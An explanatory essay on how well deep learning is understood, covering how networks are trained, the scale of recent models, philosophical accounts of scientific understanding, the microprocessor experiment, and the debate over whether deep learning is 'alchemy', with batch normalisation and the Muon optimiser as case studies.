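# Can people understand superintelligent AI, and how well is deep learning understood now?

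## How neural networks are made, and what is said not to be understood

Deep learning is the method behind most AI systems now in wide use, including chatbots and image generators. It produces neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from many simple steps. A network's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. People design the steps, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers by making repeated small corrections to them, using a large body of examples. The people who run this procedure cannot explain in detail why it works as well as it does, or how the finished network arrives at a particular answer. Researchers disagree about how serious this ignorance is and whether it will last, and their disagreement matters more if networks come to exceed people at most kinds of thinking.

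### From a function to a trained network

A neural network takes in numbers and outputs numbers. A picture enters as brightness values, and text enters as codes for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network processes these numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own adjustable numbers, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as replacing every negative value with zero. Without this function, a stack of a hundred layers could do no more than a single layer can. The adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights, and are fixed once training ends. The intermediate results, called activations, change with each input.

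Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. For the usual language model loss, the network processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is high if the network assigned a low probability to the token that did come next. Gradient descent then changes the parameters. For each parameter, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, and adjusts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

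A network with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show the arithmetic. It multiplies the input by w₁, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the resulting value, called the activation, by w₂. Suppose the training data hold a single example, in which the input 2 should produce the output 3, and the parameters start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. The activation is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the output is 1 × 1 = 1. The loss, measured as squared error, is (1 − 3)² = 4. Calculus gives the loss a slope of −8 with respect to w₁ and −4 with respect to w₂. Both slopes are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss, and raising w₁ lowers it twice as fast. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a step size, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from the parameter, so w₁ goes up by 0.4 and w₂ by 0.2.

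| | w₁ | w₂ | Activation | Output (target 3) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| After one update | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 2.16 | 0.71 |
| After two updates | 1.10 | 1.35 | 2.20 | 2.98 | 0.0005 |

Even this toy example shares some difficulties with real networks. With a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the first update would raise the output from 1 to 27 and the loss from 4 to 576. The step size is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training starts, and a bad choice can make training fail. The slope for w₁ also depends on the current value of w₂, because w₁ affects the output only through w₂. Any two positive numbers whose product is 1.5 give a loss of zero, and the starting values determine which pair training finds.

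Large networks add a great many parameters and examples to this, but the recipe has the same parts. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four of them: an architecture (the arrangement of steps), a dataset, a task in the form of a loss to reduce, and a learning rule. They write the basic learning rule in one line,

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)),

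where θ stands for all the parameters together, t counts the updates, η is the step size and ∇L is the list of slopes. The rule refers only to the loss on the training data. Good performance on data outside that set goes by the name of generalisation, and nothing in the formula promises it.

### The size of a current model

The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such recipe in unusual detail in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion parameters in 61 layers. It uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, because most of each layer is divided into 384 blocks, called experts, and a routing step picks six for each token. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other text. Each update used up to 94.4 million tokens, so training took at least about 350,000 updates. The step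 size peaked at 0.0002 and fell to a tenth of that by the end. DeepSeek trained most of the parameters with Muon, a more elaborate variant of gradient descent.

That long first stage, pre-training, produces a model that continues text. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for domains such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, first on selected examples and later by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Finally, it trained a single model to match the specialists' outputs. People made many decisions about layers, data, scores and step sizes, but they did not set any of the 1.6 trillion parameters by hand.

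Other recent models are of similar size. The French company Mistral trained its one-trillion-parameter Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia chips over roughly two months (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. Its Chinese makers released all the parameters for anyone to download. Reading them aloud at one per second, without stopping, would take about 89,000 years.

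Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a better measure of the effort behind it. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), pre-training the larger DeepSeek model took about 10²⁵ operations. The largest run on public record, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, took some fifty times as many. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks such figures, estimates it at about 5 × 10²⁶. Larger runs have probably taken place since. A forum post titled *model size scaling in 2023 2031* gives an outsider's guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a recent closed model. The trend is more certain than any single figure. Epoch AI (2026) calculates that since 2020 the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Fivefold annual growth multiplies compute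 by about 3,000 in five years.

### Why "black box" misleads

Anyone who holds a neural network's parameters can read each of them, run the network on any input and record all the activations. Whoever runs the training can also record the loss and every slope at every update. People often call neural networks black boxes, but in the ordinary sense a black box is a device whose insides an observer has to guess from what goes in and what comes out. Simon and colleagues use the phrase in their opening sentence, then show what is wrong with it: "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." In this respect deep learning researchers are better off than most scientists, who have to infer the equations that govern a system from observations, because people wrote down the equations for a neural network before it existed.

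In their account, the obstacle is complexity. The learning dynamics are nonlinear, and there are trillions of parameters, each changing in a way that depends on the others. The data are also hard to describe simply, even though a researcher can inspect any item. The two-parameter network shows why access to the numbers explains so little. Knowing that w₁ = 1.10 reveals almost nothing about what that network does, because w₁ could be 0.3 or 40 and the network would behave the same way if the other parameter changed to match. Only the product of the two parameters matters, and anyone can work that out on paper, but nobody has a comparable shortcut for 2.8 trillion parameters.

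Secrecy is a separate problem from complexity. Companies keep the parameters of many of the strongest models private, so outsiders cannot inspect those parameters unless the owner releases them. Publishing the parameters of Kimi K3 let outsiders inspect one very large model, but did not make it less complex.

### Training, model and output

"We do not understand AI" can mean at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

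The claim that neural networks are not understood can be about the training process, meaning why a particular recipe and data produce a capable network at all, and why one variant succeeds where another fails. During the training of *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, the loss sometimes rose suddenly. Going back to an earlier saved state helped for a while, but the spikes returned. The engineers noticed that spikes coincided with extreme values in the expert layers and that the routing step seemed to make those values worse. They found that two remedies worked with little drawback. One was to respond to each spike by temporarily using a slightly older copy of the parameters to pick the experts for each token, and the other was to cap certain activations at 10. *DeepSeek-V4* says that why these remedies work "remains an open question", and the company published them partly in the hope that somebody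 else would find out. The engineers had measurements and a reasonable suspicion about the cause of the spikes, but no theory that would have let them predict the cause or the remedies.

The statement can also be about the trained model, the particular set of numbers that training produces. In this sense, it means that people don't know what steps the network takes to turn a given input into an output. A complete theory of training would not automatically reveal those steps, just as knowing how soil, light and water affect growth does not tell a gardener why one branch forks where it does. Conversely, a researcher might trace exactly how a trained network adds two numbers without knowing why training produced that method.

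Or it can be about what the model produces, such as a summary, a computer program, a proof or a plan. A reader can check a summary against the original document, or follow a proof line by line, without knowing anything about neural networks. But the reader learns little this way about the process behind the output. A correct summary may come from a mechanism that will fail badly on the next document. Still, outputs are what most people have to deal with, and they can also be hard to understand, for example because they are long or contain ideas the reader has not met before.

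### Two claims

The best-known statement that present models are poorly understood comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", that outsiders are right to find this worrying, and that the situation is essentially without precedent in the history of technology. In ordinary software, he explains, a video game character speaks a line of dialogue because a programmer put it there, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake in a task it usually gets right. He borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". People set the conditions, and the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

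Amodei's account is compatible with that of Simon and colleagues, although he calls the models opaque and they deny that opacity is the problem. Like them, he describes the vast tables of numbers inside a model as visible. He says we lack an explanation of how those numbers produce an output such as a summary. His complaint is mainly about the trained model, which he considers partly understood. By his figures, Anthropic's researchers had already found, in one mid-sized model, more than 30 million "features", patterns inside the network that stand for something. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

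Anthropic sells these systems and also funds research into how they work, so Amodei had an interest in presenting the problem as both serious and solvable. But university researchers say much the same, and were still saying it a year later. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which appeared in April 2026, predicts a physics-like theory of training and proposes to call it "learning mechanics". Most of its fourteen authors work at universities. Yet the paper also says that "our understanding remains primitive", that practitioners still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that the mysteries are arguably deeper than they were one or two decades ago. Critics have compared the field to alchemy.

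The second claim concerns systems that do not exist yet. A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it is superhuman only at chess. The claim is that a superintelligence, trained with vastly more compute than today's models, would be entirely beyond human understanding, however long people studied it and whatever tools they had.

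People's failure to explain something so far does not show that they never could. The failure reflects the current state of research, and scientists have often explained things that their predecessors could not. The claim that people could never explain it is about the limits of human minds or about the systems themselves, and it needs its own argument. Growth in compute is not enough on its own to support that claim, because compute measures the work of training, some of which goes into processing more data rather than into a bigger network.

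Amodei accepts the first claim and bets against at least a strong form of the second. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" on researchers having, within five to ten years, a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, something like a medical scan. He worried that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive before such a method was ready, as early as 2026 or 2027. He could be right about diagnosis even if nobody could understand the models as a whole, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a brain scan without being able to explain how the brain thinks.

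## What it means to understand a system

The word "understand" covers several different achievements, and people who disagree about whether anyone understands neural networks often have different ones in mind.

### Four meanings

People can understand the network with two parameters, which training left at 1.10 and 1.35, in several ways. Someone who has watched it run can predict that an input of 2 will give an output close to 3. Someone else can explain the mechanism by going through its three steps of arithmetic. A third person might know what a change would do, for example that doubling w₁ and halving w₂ would leave every output the same. A fourth might have a short description, "multiply positive numbers by about 1.5 and turn the rest into zero", without ever having seen the parameters. Anyone who knows the mechanism of a network this small can work out the rest by hand, but people can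 list every step of the arithmetic in a network with a trillion parameters and still not know what it will do until they run it.

In the philosopher Henk de Regt's theory, which goes back to *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003), scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory they find intelligible, and the explanation fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing exact calculations, so finding out what a system does by running it does not pass this test. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to nine fields. A geologist, for instance, can see without equations that the higher a river stands above the surrounding plain, the more likely a flood is to send it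 down a new course. The paper treats the test as sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, since fields such as biology may need other tests.

Intelligibility in this sense depends on scientists' skills and background knowledge as well as on the theory, so a theory that baffles one generation may be easy for the next to use. Any claim about what people could never understand has to allow for such changes.

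### Short descriptions

Many AI researchers emphasise brevity when they describe what it means to understand a system. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn to read those lines and adapt them to new problems. Anyone can also inspect the trained network's millions of weights, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog. They argue that the difference is length. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for playing the board game Go well, despite many instruction books.

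They suspect that networks with broad abilities may never have a short description, because the world they learn from is full of arbitrary detail. For example, no principle would let anyone deduce that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns hold them. This is a good argument about what a network knows, but it applies less clearly to how the network works. An encyclopaedia is also full of facts that nobody could deduce, yet a reader can still understand how its articles are arranged and how to find one.

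In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) define understanding as having a mental model that captures how the parts of a subject depend on one another, well enough to predict new cases. They explain that understanding and brevity tend to go together because people don't need to store what they can predict. Johannes Kepler, for example, reduced the astronomer Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary observations to three laws by finding a pattern in the planets' motions, and that pattern also predicts where Venus will be next month. But brevity doesn't require understanding, since a stenographer could have shortened the catalogue by copying it in shorthand without learning anything about planets.

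The mathematics is simple. Let L(D) be the length of the raw data, L(M) the length of a model, and L(D|M) the length of whatever the model fails to predict. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

Suppose the data are the letters AB written 500 times, which makes 1,000 characters, with ten misprints. The model "repeat AB 500 times" takes 19 characters. The positions of the misprints take another 30 digits, so the total is 49 characters instead of 1,000.

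A description can also be too short to be useful. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the rest of basic logic with a single symbol, ↑, which means "not both". But "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and longer statements are hard to read. Similarly, Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers had compressed image classifiers to about 100,000 parameters, but people could not understand the small versions either.

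Queloz and Beckmann think people prize brief, principled accounts partly because they have to show others what they know and teach it. Training doesn't pressure neural networks to do either. Queloz and Beckmann expect systems trained only to predict well to develop "opaque understanding", which is highly predictive but too complicated to communicate, so a network could understand its subject without anyone understanding the network.

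### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system needs to be explained at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, including how the system represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. The problem it solves is addition, so the order of the items doesn't change the bill. Its algorithm might add digits column by column and carry, and either gears or chips could implement that. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) similarly illustrates that a laptop running Python or a person sorting index cards by hand can carry out the same algorithm.

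For a language model, analysis at the computational level starts from the training objective, which people wrote. The objective alone can yield surprising predictions, without anyone looking inside the model. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the prediction that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where its frequency should not matter. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, a number people write less often.

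The implementation level is also well understood, since people designed the chips and can read every parameter. The gap is at the middle level, the algorithm, and researchers do not even agree on where that level begins. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, count the model's long series of matrix multiplications as its algorithm. All three levels then seem to be known, which makes it puzzling that nobody can predict a model's abilities from them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, assign the multiplications to implementation, which seems the better choice. A network with random parameters performs the same kinds of multiplication and outputs gibberish, so the multiplications cannot explain why a trained network can translate or add.

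An explanation can match a network's outputs without describing the algorithm the network uses. One child may work out 7 × 8 by adding seven eights while another recalls it from a table, and both will answer 56. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's too. The difference starts to matter on unfamiliar inputs such as 13 × 17, which the child who memorised the table may be unable to answer.

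### A table of answers and an unexplained drug

Suppose a printed table lists every possible position in tic-tac-toe with the best move beside it. Its owner can predict every answer, explain the mechanism completely (find the row, read the move), and know that changing one entry will change one answer. Yet the owner may understand nothing about tic-tac-toe, and so be unable to work out a missing row from the rules of the game. Knowing a network's arithmetic is a lot like knowing how to use the table. But a language model is far too small to be a table of this kind. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table covering every possible ten-token text would need 10⁵⁰ rows, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth. A language model handles far longer texts with a tiny fraction of that many parameters, so it must be using regularities of some kind, which researchers can look for.

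Now suppose trials show that a drug lowers blood pressure in most patients, but nobody knows how. Doctors can state briefly what this one intervention does, and for patients like those in the trials that may be all they need to know. But without trying it, they have little basis for predicting what the drug will do to someone who has a rare liver disease or is taking a new medicine. Similarly, DeepSeek's remedies for its loss spikes worked in those training runs, but there is no theory that predicts when they would stop working.

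Still, people can make a lot of progress this way. De Regt and colleagues give the example of early steam engines. Boilers kept exploding, so engineers had to develop working models of boiler pressure, corrosion and the strength of materials long before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics.

### The microprocessor experiment

Brain scientists have long hoped that enough data would let them work out how the brain processes information. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) explored that hope in a fable in which a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the hope experimentally on a machine whose workings people already knew.

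Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had removed the casing of several chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon and mapped how the processor's 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. That team used the map to build a simulator accurate enough to run old video games. The simulator produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording chose *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing.

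Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded signals switch on other parts, such as the registers that hold numbers and the unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this description.

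| Method | What it found | What the chip really does |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several distinct "types" | It has one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped just one | Transistors serve simple functions such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Relating each transistor's switching to screen brightness | A few follow brightness closely | Those transistors have no direct link to brightness |
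| Correlating transistors | Weak links between pairs, strong coordination overall | The interactions are very simple |
| Averaging activity by region | Rhythms much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's activity | Some real influences, some false ones and some missed | The parts influence each other in known ways |
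| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns match the clock and the read–write signal | Both signals exist but explain little of the processing |

Most of these results would look respectable in a neuroscience paper. A careless reader of the second row might conclude that a transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*. But none of the methods came close to revealing how the processor fetches and decodes instructions, or how its gates form adders and its adders form the arithmetic unit.

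Jonas and Kording give several reasons. A game uses many parts of the chip at once, so damaging one transistor reveals little about what it does. They would have learned more from the damage if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single sum. The method that reduced the activity to six patterns did not look for a hierarchy and could find only linear relationships, while transistors are strongly nonlinear. Most importantly, the methods were not guided by any hypothesis about what to look for. Someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could have searched for them. Jonas and Kording conclude only that neuroscientists "would not understand [the chip] given the approaches they are currently taking", not that they are incapable of understanding it.

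They call their own use of the methods naïve, and a processor differs from a brain in many ways. But the chip should have been easier to understand, because it is small and deterministic, and the simulator allowed any experiment on it. The result shows that researchers can have complete data and many true findings without understanding a system. It also shows that a system may be understandable even when a set of methods fails to explain it, since a short, teachable account of the chip already existed. This second lesson applies only partly to neural networks, because engineers arranged the chip in modules so that they could design it, and nobody did the same for the inside of a trained network.

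### Whose understanding counts

Discussions of AI now often use terms that the philosopher Paul Humphreys used to describe computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether to accept the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

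Large networks meet the stronger definition if every multiplication counts as relevant. By a common rule of thumb (two operations per active parameter), the larger DeepSeek model needs about 100 billion operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation per second without sleep would take about 3,100 years, and no research could change that. But a person couldn't do all the arithmetic behind a weather forecast either, and meteorologists still understand a fair amount about why their forecasts come out as they do.

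Beisbart (2021) criticizes this weakness in *Opacity thought through*. Which elements are relevant depends on what someone is trying to find out, and Humphreys does not settle how finely to divide the process. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the extent that people find it hard to know and understand why its results arise. On that definition, research can make a network less opaque without anyone checking more of its multiplications by hand.

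One person doesn't have to understand everything. Humphreys notes that scientists already divide up work so that no individual understands all of it. It is more disputed whether tools may share the work. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its original proof needed a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. Beisbart recounts that the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko held that mathematicians could not survey such a proof. Paul Teller replied that they had surveyed it, with the help of a computer. Teller's view seems right as long as people understand why those checks, if correct, establish the theorem.

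A community can also know all the relevant facts without understanding how they fit together. De Regt and colleagues describe how one group of earth scientists studied when a river's fork becomes unstable, while another studied how rivers abandon their channels. Researchers didn't recognise until the early 21st century that the first process is an important part of the second.

Lillicrap and Kording also raise the possibility that only superhuman machines will be able to understand a trained network. If such a machine reported only that a network was safe, people might have good reason to believe it without understanding the network themselves.

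### Enough for a purpose

Even the textbook account of the 6502 is incomplete, since it describes registers and adders but not what most individual transistors do. Engineers routinely choose what to omit. De Regt and colleagues point out that when a machine breaks down, engineers describe the faulty component in detail and the rest only in outline, and they value explanations that help them redesign the machine. In the essay that inspired the microprocessor experiment, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio, and he took the ability to repair a broken system as the test of understanding it. An engineer who wants to stop a loss spike needs to understand much less about a model than a regulator who wants to know whether it will ever deceive its users.

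A workable standard for neural networks is that people understand a training process, a trained model or one of its outputs, for a given purpose, if they have an account of it that is much shorter than the thing itself and has predictive power. The account must let them predict, without simply running the thing it describes, what will happen in new cases and after untried changes. If they claim that the account describes the network's mechanism, they must also show that its steps match the network's own. No one person has to know the whole account, and computers can check parts of it, as long as people can follow how the parts fit together. By this standard, a system would be beyond human comprehension only if no such account existed for the purposes people care about, or if one existed but people could not learn it even by dividing up the work.

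## Whether deep learning is alchemy

### The 2017 talk

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises the charge that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well in practice but that they understood very poorly.

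Rahimi meant this only partly as an insult. He credited alchemists with advances in metallurgy, medicines, textile dyes and glassmaking. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold and cure diseases with leeches. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service, but he did not want it behind systems that "govern healthcare and mediate our civic dialogue" (Synced, 2017).

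One of Rahimi's examples came from an engineer whose training runs went from an error rate under 25% to almost 100% after another team changed how the software rounded numbers. In another, Rahimi trained about the simplest deep network there is, with two layers and no nonlinear function. Gradient descent made fast progress and then stalled, well short of a solution that an older algorithm found easily. Batch normalisation was widely used at the time, and he asked whether anyone in the audience had seen evidence for the usual explanation of why it works.

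His charge amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Researchers find methods by trial and error.
2. The reasons they give for a method's success are often wrong.
3. Nobody can say in advance which new method will work.

Trial and error alone would not make a field alchemy, since drug companies also screen thousands of compounds to find one that works. The charge depends more on the claims that researchers give wrong reasons for why their methods work and fail to predict results. Batch normalisation is a good test of the first claim.

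### Batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the technique. During training, a network processes examples in batches. For each activation, batch normalisation subtracts the batch's average, μ, and divides by its standard deviation, σ:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ.

If four examples produce the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation changes the values to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then rescales and shifts the results using two more parameters learned in training. With this change, an image classifier reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps.

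Ioffe and Szegedy also explained why batch normalisation helps. Each layer learns from the outputs of the layers before it, but every update changes those layers too, so each layer has to keep adapting as the distribution of its inputs changes. They named this problem "internal covariate shift" and argued that batch normalisation reduces it by keeping the average and spread of those inputs steady. Their explanation was plausible and became the standard one.

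Three years later Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the standard explanation that batch normalisation helps by making the layers' inputs more stable. They trained an image network without batch normalisation, with it, and with it followed by random noise whose average and spread changed at every step. The noise made the layers' inputs less stable than in the plain network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the plain one. If the standard explanation had been right, it should have lost that advantage. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

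Santurkar and colleagues then defined the shift more broadly, as how much the slopes for one layer change when training updates the layers before it. By this measure, batch normalisation often increased the shift.

They proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, meaning that its slopes change less abruptly as the parameters move, so training can safely take larger steps. They supported this with measurements and with proofs about adding batch normalisation to a single layer. They also found that other kinds of normalisation that did not control the spread worked about as well, and suggested that batch normalisation's success might be "somewhat serendipitous".

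*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) cast doubt on their explanation as well, pointing out that in one experiment they had measured smoothness over a distance 30 times as long as a training step. Over the actual step length, batch normalisation did not make the loss any smoother, yet the network still trained faster with it. The 2021 experiments used small networks and calculated each update from the whole dataset, so they do not settle what happens in ordinary training, and batch normalisation may still help by making larger steps possible. Another candidate explanation, from *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018), is that the technique separates the length of a layer's weights from their direction, so that training can adjust each on its own.

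Language models mostly use a relative of batch normalisation that calculates the average and spread within each token's activations. Many researchers thought networks needed such a layer, until Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced it with the function tanh(αx), which calculates no averages. This function scales small values almost proportionally and squashes extreme ones. In language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the replacement changed the final loss by at most 0.01. Zhu and colleagues suspect that normalisation matters because it squashes extreme values. DeepSeek's remedy of capping certain activations at 10 is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it.

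Researchers therefore have good evidence against the original explanation, and they have several partial replacements but no agreed account. This supports Rahimi's claim about wrong reasons. It also counts against calling deep learning "alchemy", because a small experiment refuted a popular belief, and the people who ran it cited his talk and thanked him and Recht for their comments.

### Taking methods apart

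Rahimi and several colleagues presented more cases at a conference in April 2018, and Matthew Hutson covered them in a *Science* article, *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* Hutson reported that when researchers stripped most of the complexity out of a leading translation program, it translated from English into German and French better and more efficiently, so the program's designers had misjudged what the extra parts were for. The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár told him about the opposite problem, in which a method's central idea is flawed and its good results come entirely from tricks added on top.

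Rahimi wanted researchers to routinely do ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time, and to check whether an improvement in one area made performance worse in another. François Chollet, then at Google, complained of "cargo-cult practices" in the same article, according to an extract on MindBlog (2018). He said researchers had favourite ways of setting the step size without knowing why one was better than another.

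Ablation can show that a part is useless, but it is worse at showing what a useful part does. Jonas and Kording found which transistors a processor needed to run a video game, but learned little about how the processor worked.

### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, which calls the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agrees that understanding is good, but says that inventing new methods is also a goal, and that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. He lists the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He says this is because theorists prefer simple phenomena and do not take on a complicated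 one until it has practical importance.

He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. He said researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that the networks worked, because nobody could prove that training would succeed. In his view, they turned to methods that had better theory but worse results, like someone looking under a street light for keys they dropped elsewhere. He wrote that blaming the field for its missing theory was like blaming James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, the founder of thermodynamics, and that Rahimi should work on the theory if he was unhappy with it.

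The steam engine is LeCun's best example. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Carnot published his theory in 1824. His other examples are more mixed. Johannes Kepler explained how a telescope forms an image in 1611, only three years after the first telescopes appeared. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without a full theory of wings, but they had already built a wind tunnel, found that the published lift figures were unreliable, and measured their own. James Clerk Maxwell predicted radio waves in the 1860s, decades before anyone used them to send a message. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

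These cases show that it is normal for an invention to work before anyone can explain it. They do not show that an explanation will follow, because LeCun chose only inventions that were later explained. Alchemists had working recipes for well over a thousand years before chemistry could explain them. Waiting for an explanation can also do harm, as the early boiler explosions show. The Wright brothers' wind tunnel tests were the kind of work Rahimi was asking for, because they produced simple measurements of one component, which other people could check and use.

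Cryptography is a less comforting precedent. The *Windows on Theory* post compares alchemy with cryptography before 20th-century work gave it a mathematical basis. People could believe the older ciphers were secure until somebody broke them. A record of success is weak evidence that a method is reliable if the failure that matters has not yet had a chance to occur.

LeCun is right about the harm of ignoring neural networks, but Rahimi had not proposed giving up methods that lacked a theory. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) says that LeCun, who saw deep learning as engineering rather than alchemy, was partly answering points that Rahimi never made. Rahimi was conciliatory in his *Response to Yann LeCun*, agreeing that alchemical approaches are important because they speed up work and fix immediate problems. He thought the problem was more with teaching than with theory. Experts like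 LeCun had built up intuitions over many experiments, and the results looked like magic to newcomers. He wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let other people learn what the experts knew.

The argument continued in February 2019, when the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton held a workshop called "Deep Learning: Alchemy or Science?" LeCun spoke there on "The Epistemology of Deep Learning" and again argued that theory tends to follow invention.

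### Adam and Muon

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into changes to the parameters, is a current case of success without a full explanation. Plain gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same step size. For about a decade the usual choice for large models was Adam, which also tracks how large each parameter's slopes have recently been and divides by that, so that a parameter with small slopes still moves. Muon, which appeared in 2024, treats the slopes for a whole layer as a matrix, G. Linear algebra can split any such matrix into a set of directions, each with a strength:

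G = U S Vᵀ.

U and V hold the directions and S holds the strengths. Muon discards S and moves the parameters along UVᵀ. If the slopes have a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first, while Muon moves equally far in both. In practice, Muon uses a running average of recent slopes, and it approximates this calculation to save time.

The optimiser Muon works very well. *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring language models with a publicly disclosed optimiser all use Muon, one of its variants or a version of Adam, and that Muon and its variants are the most common. But the paper also proves that Muon fails on a very simple problem, finding the average of a lopsided set of numbers. For almost every batch size, it does not settle on the right answer however long it runs.

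A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose nine in ten of the numbers are 0 and the rest are 10, so the average is 1. With only one parameter, Muon keeps little more than the sign of the slope. Trained on one example at a time, it would get nine pushes towards 0 for every push towards 10 and end up near 0. Gradient descent avoids this because the rare pushes towards 10 are larger. Do and colleagues also prove that Muon's error shrinks as the batches grow, which may be why the flaw does little harm in practice.

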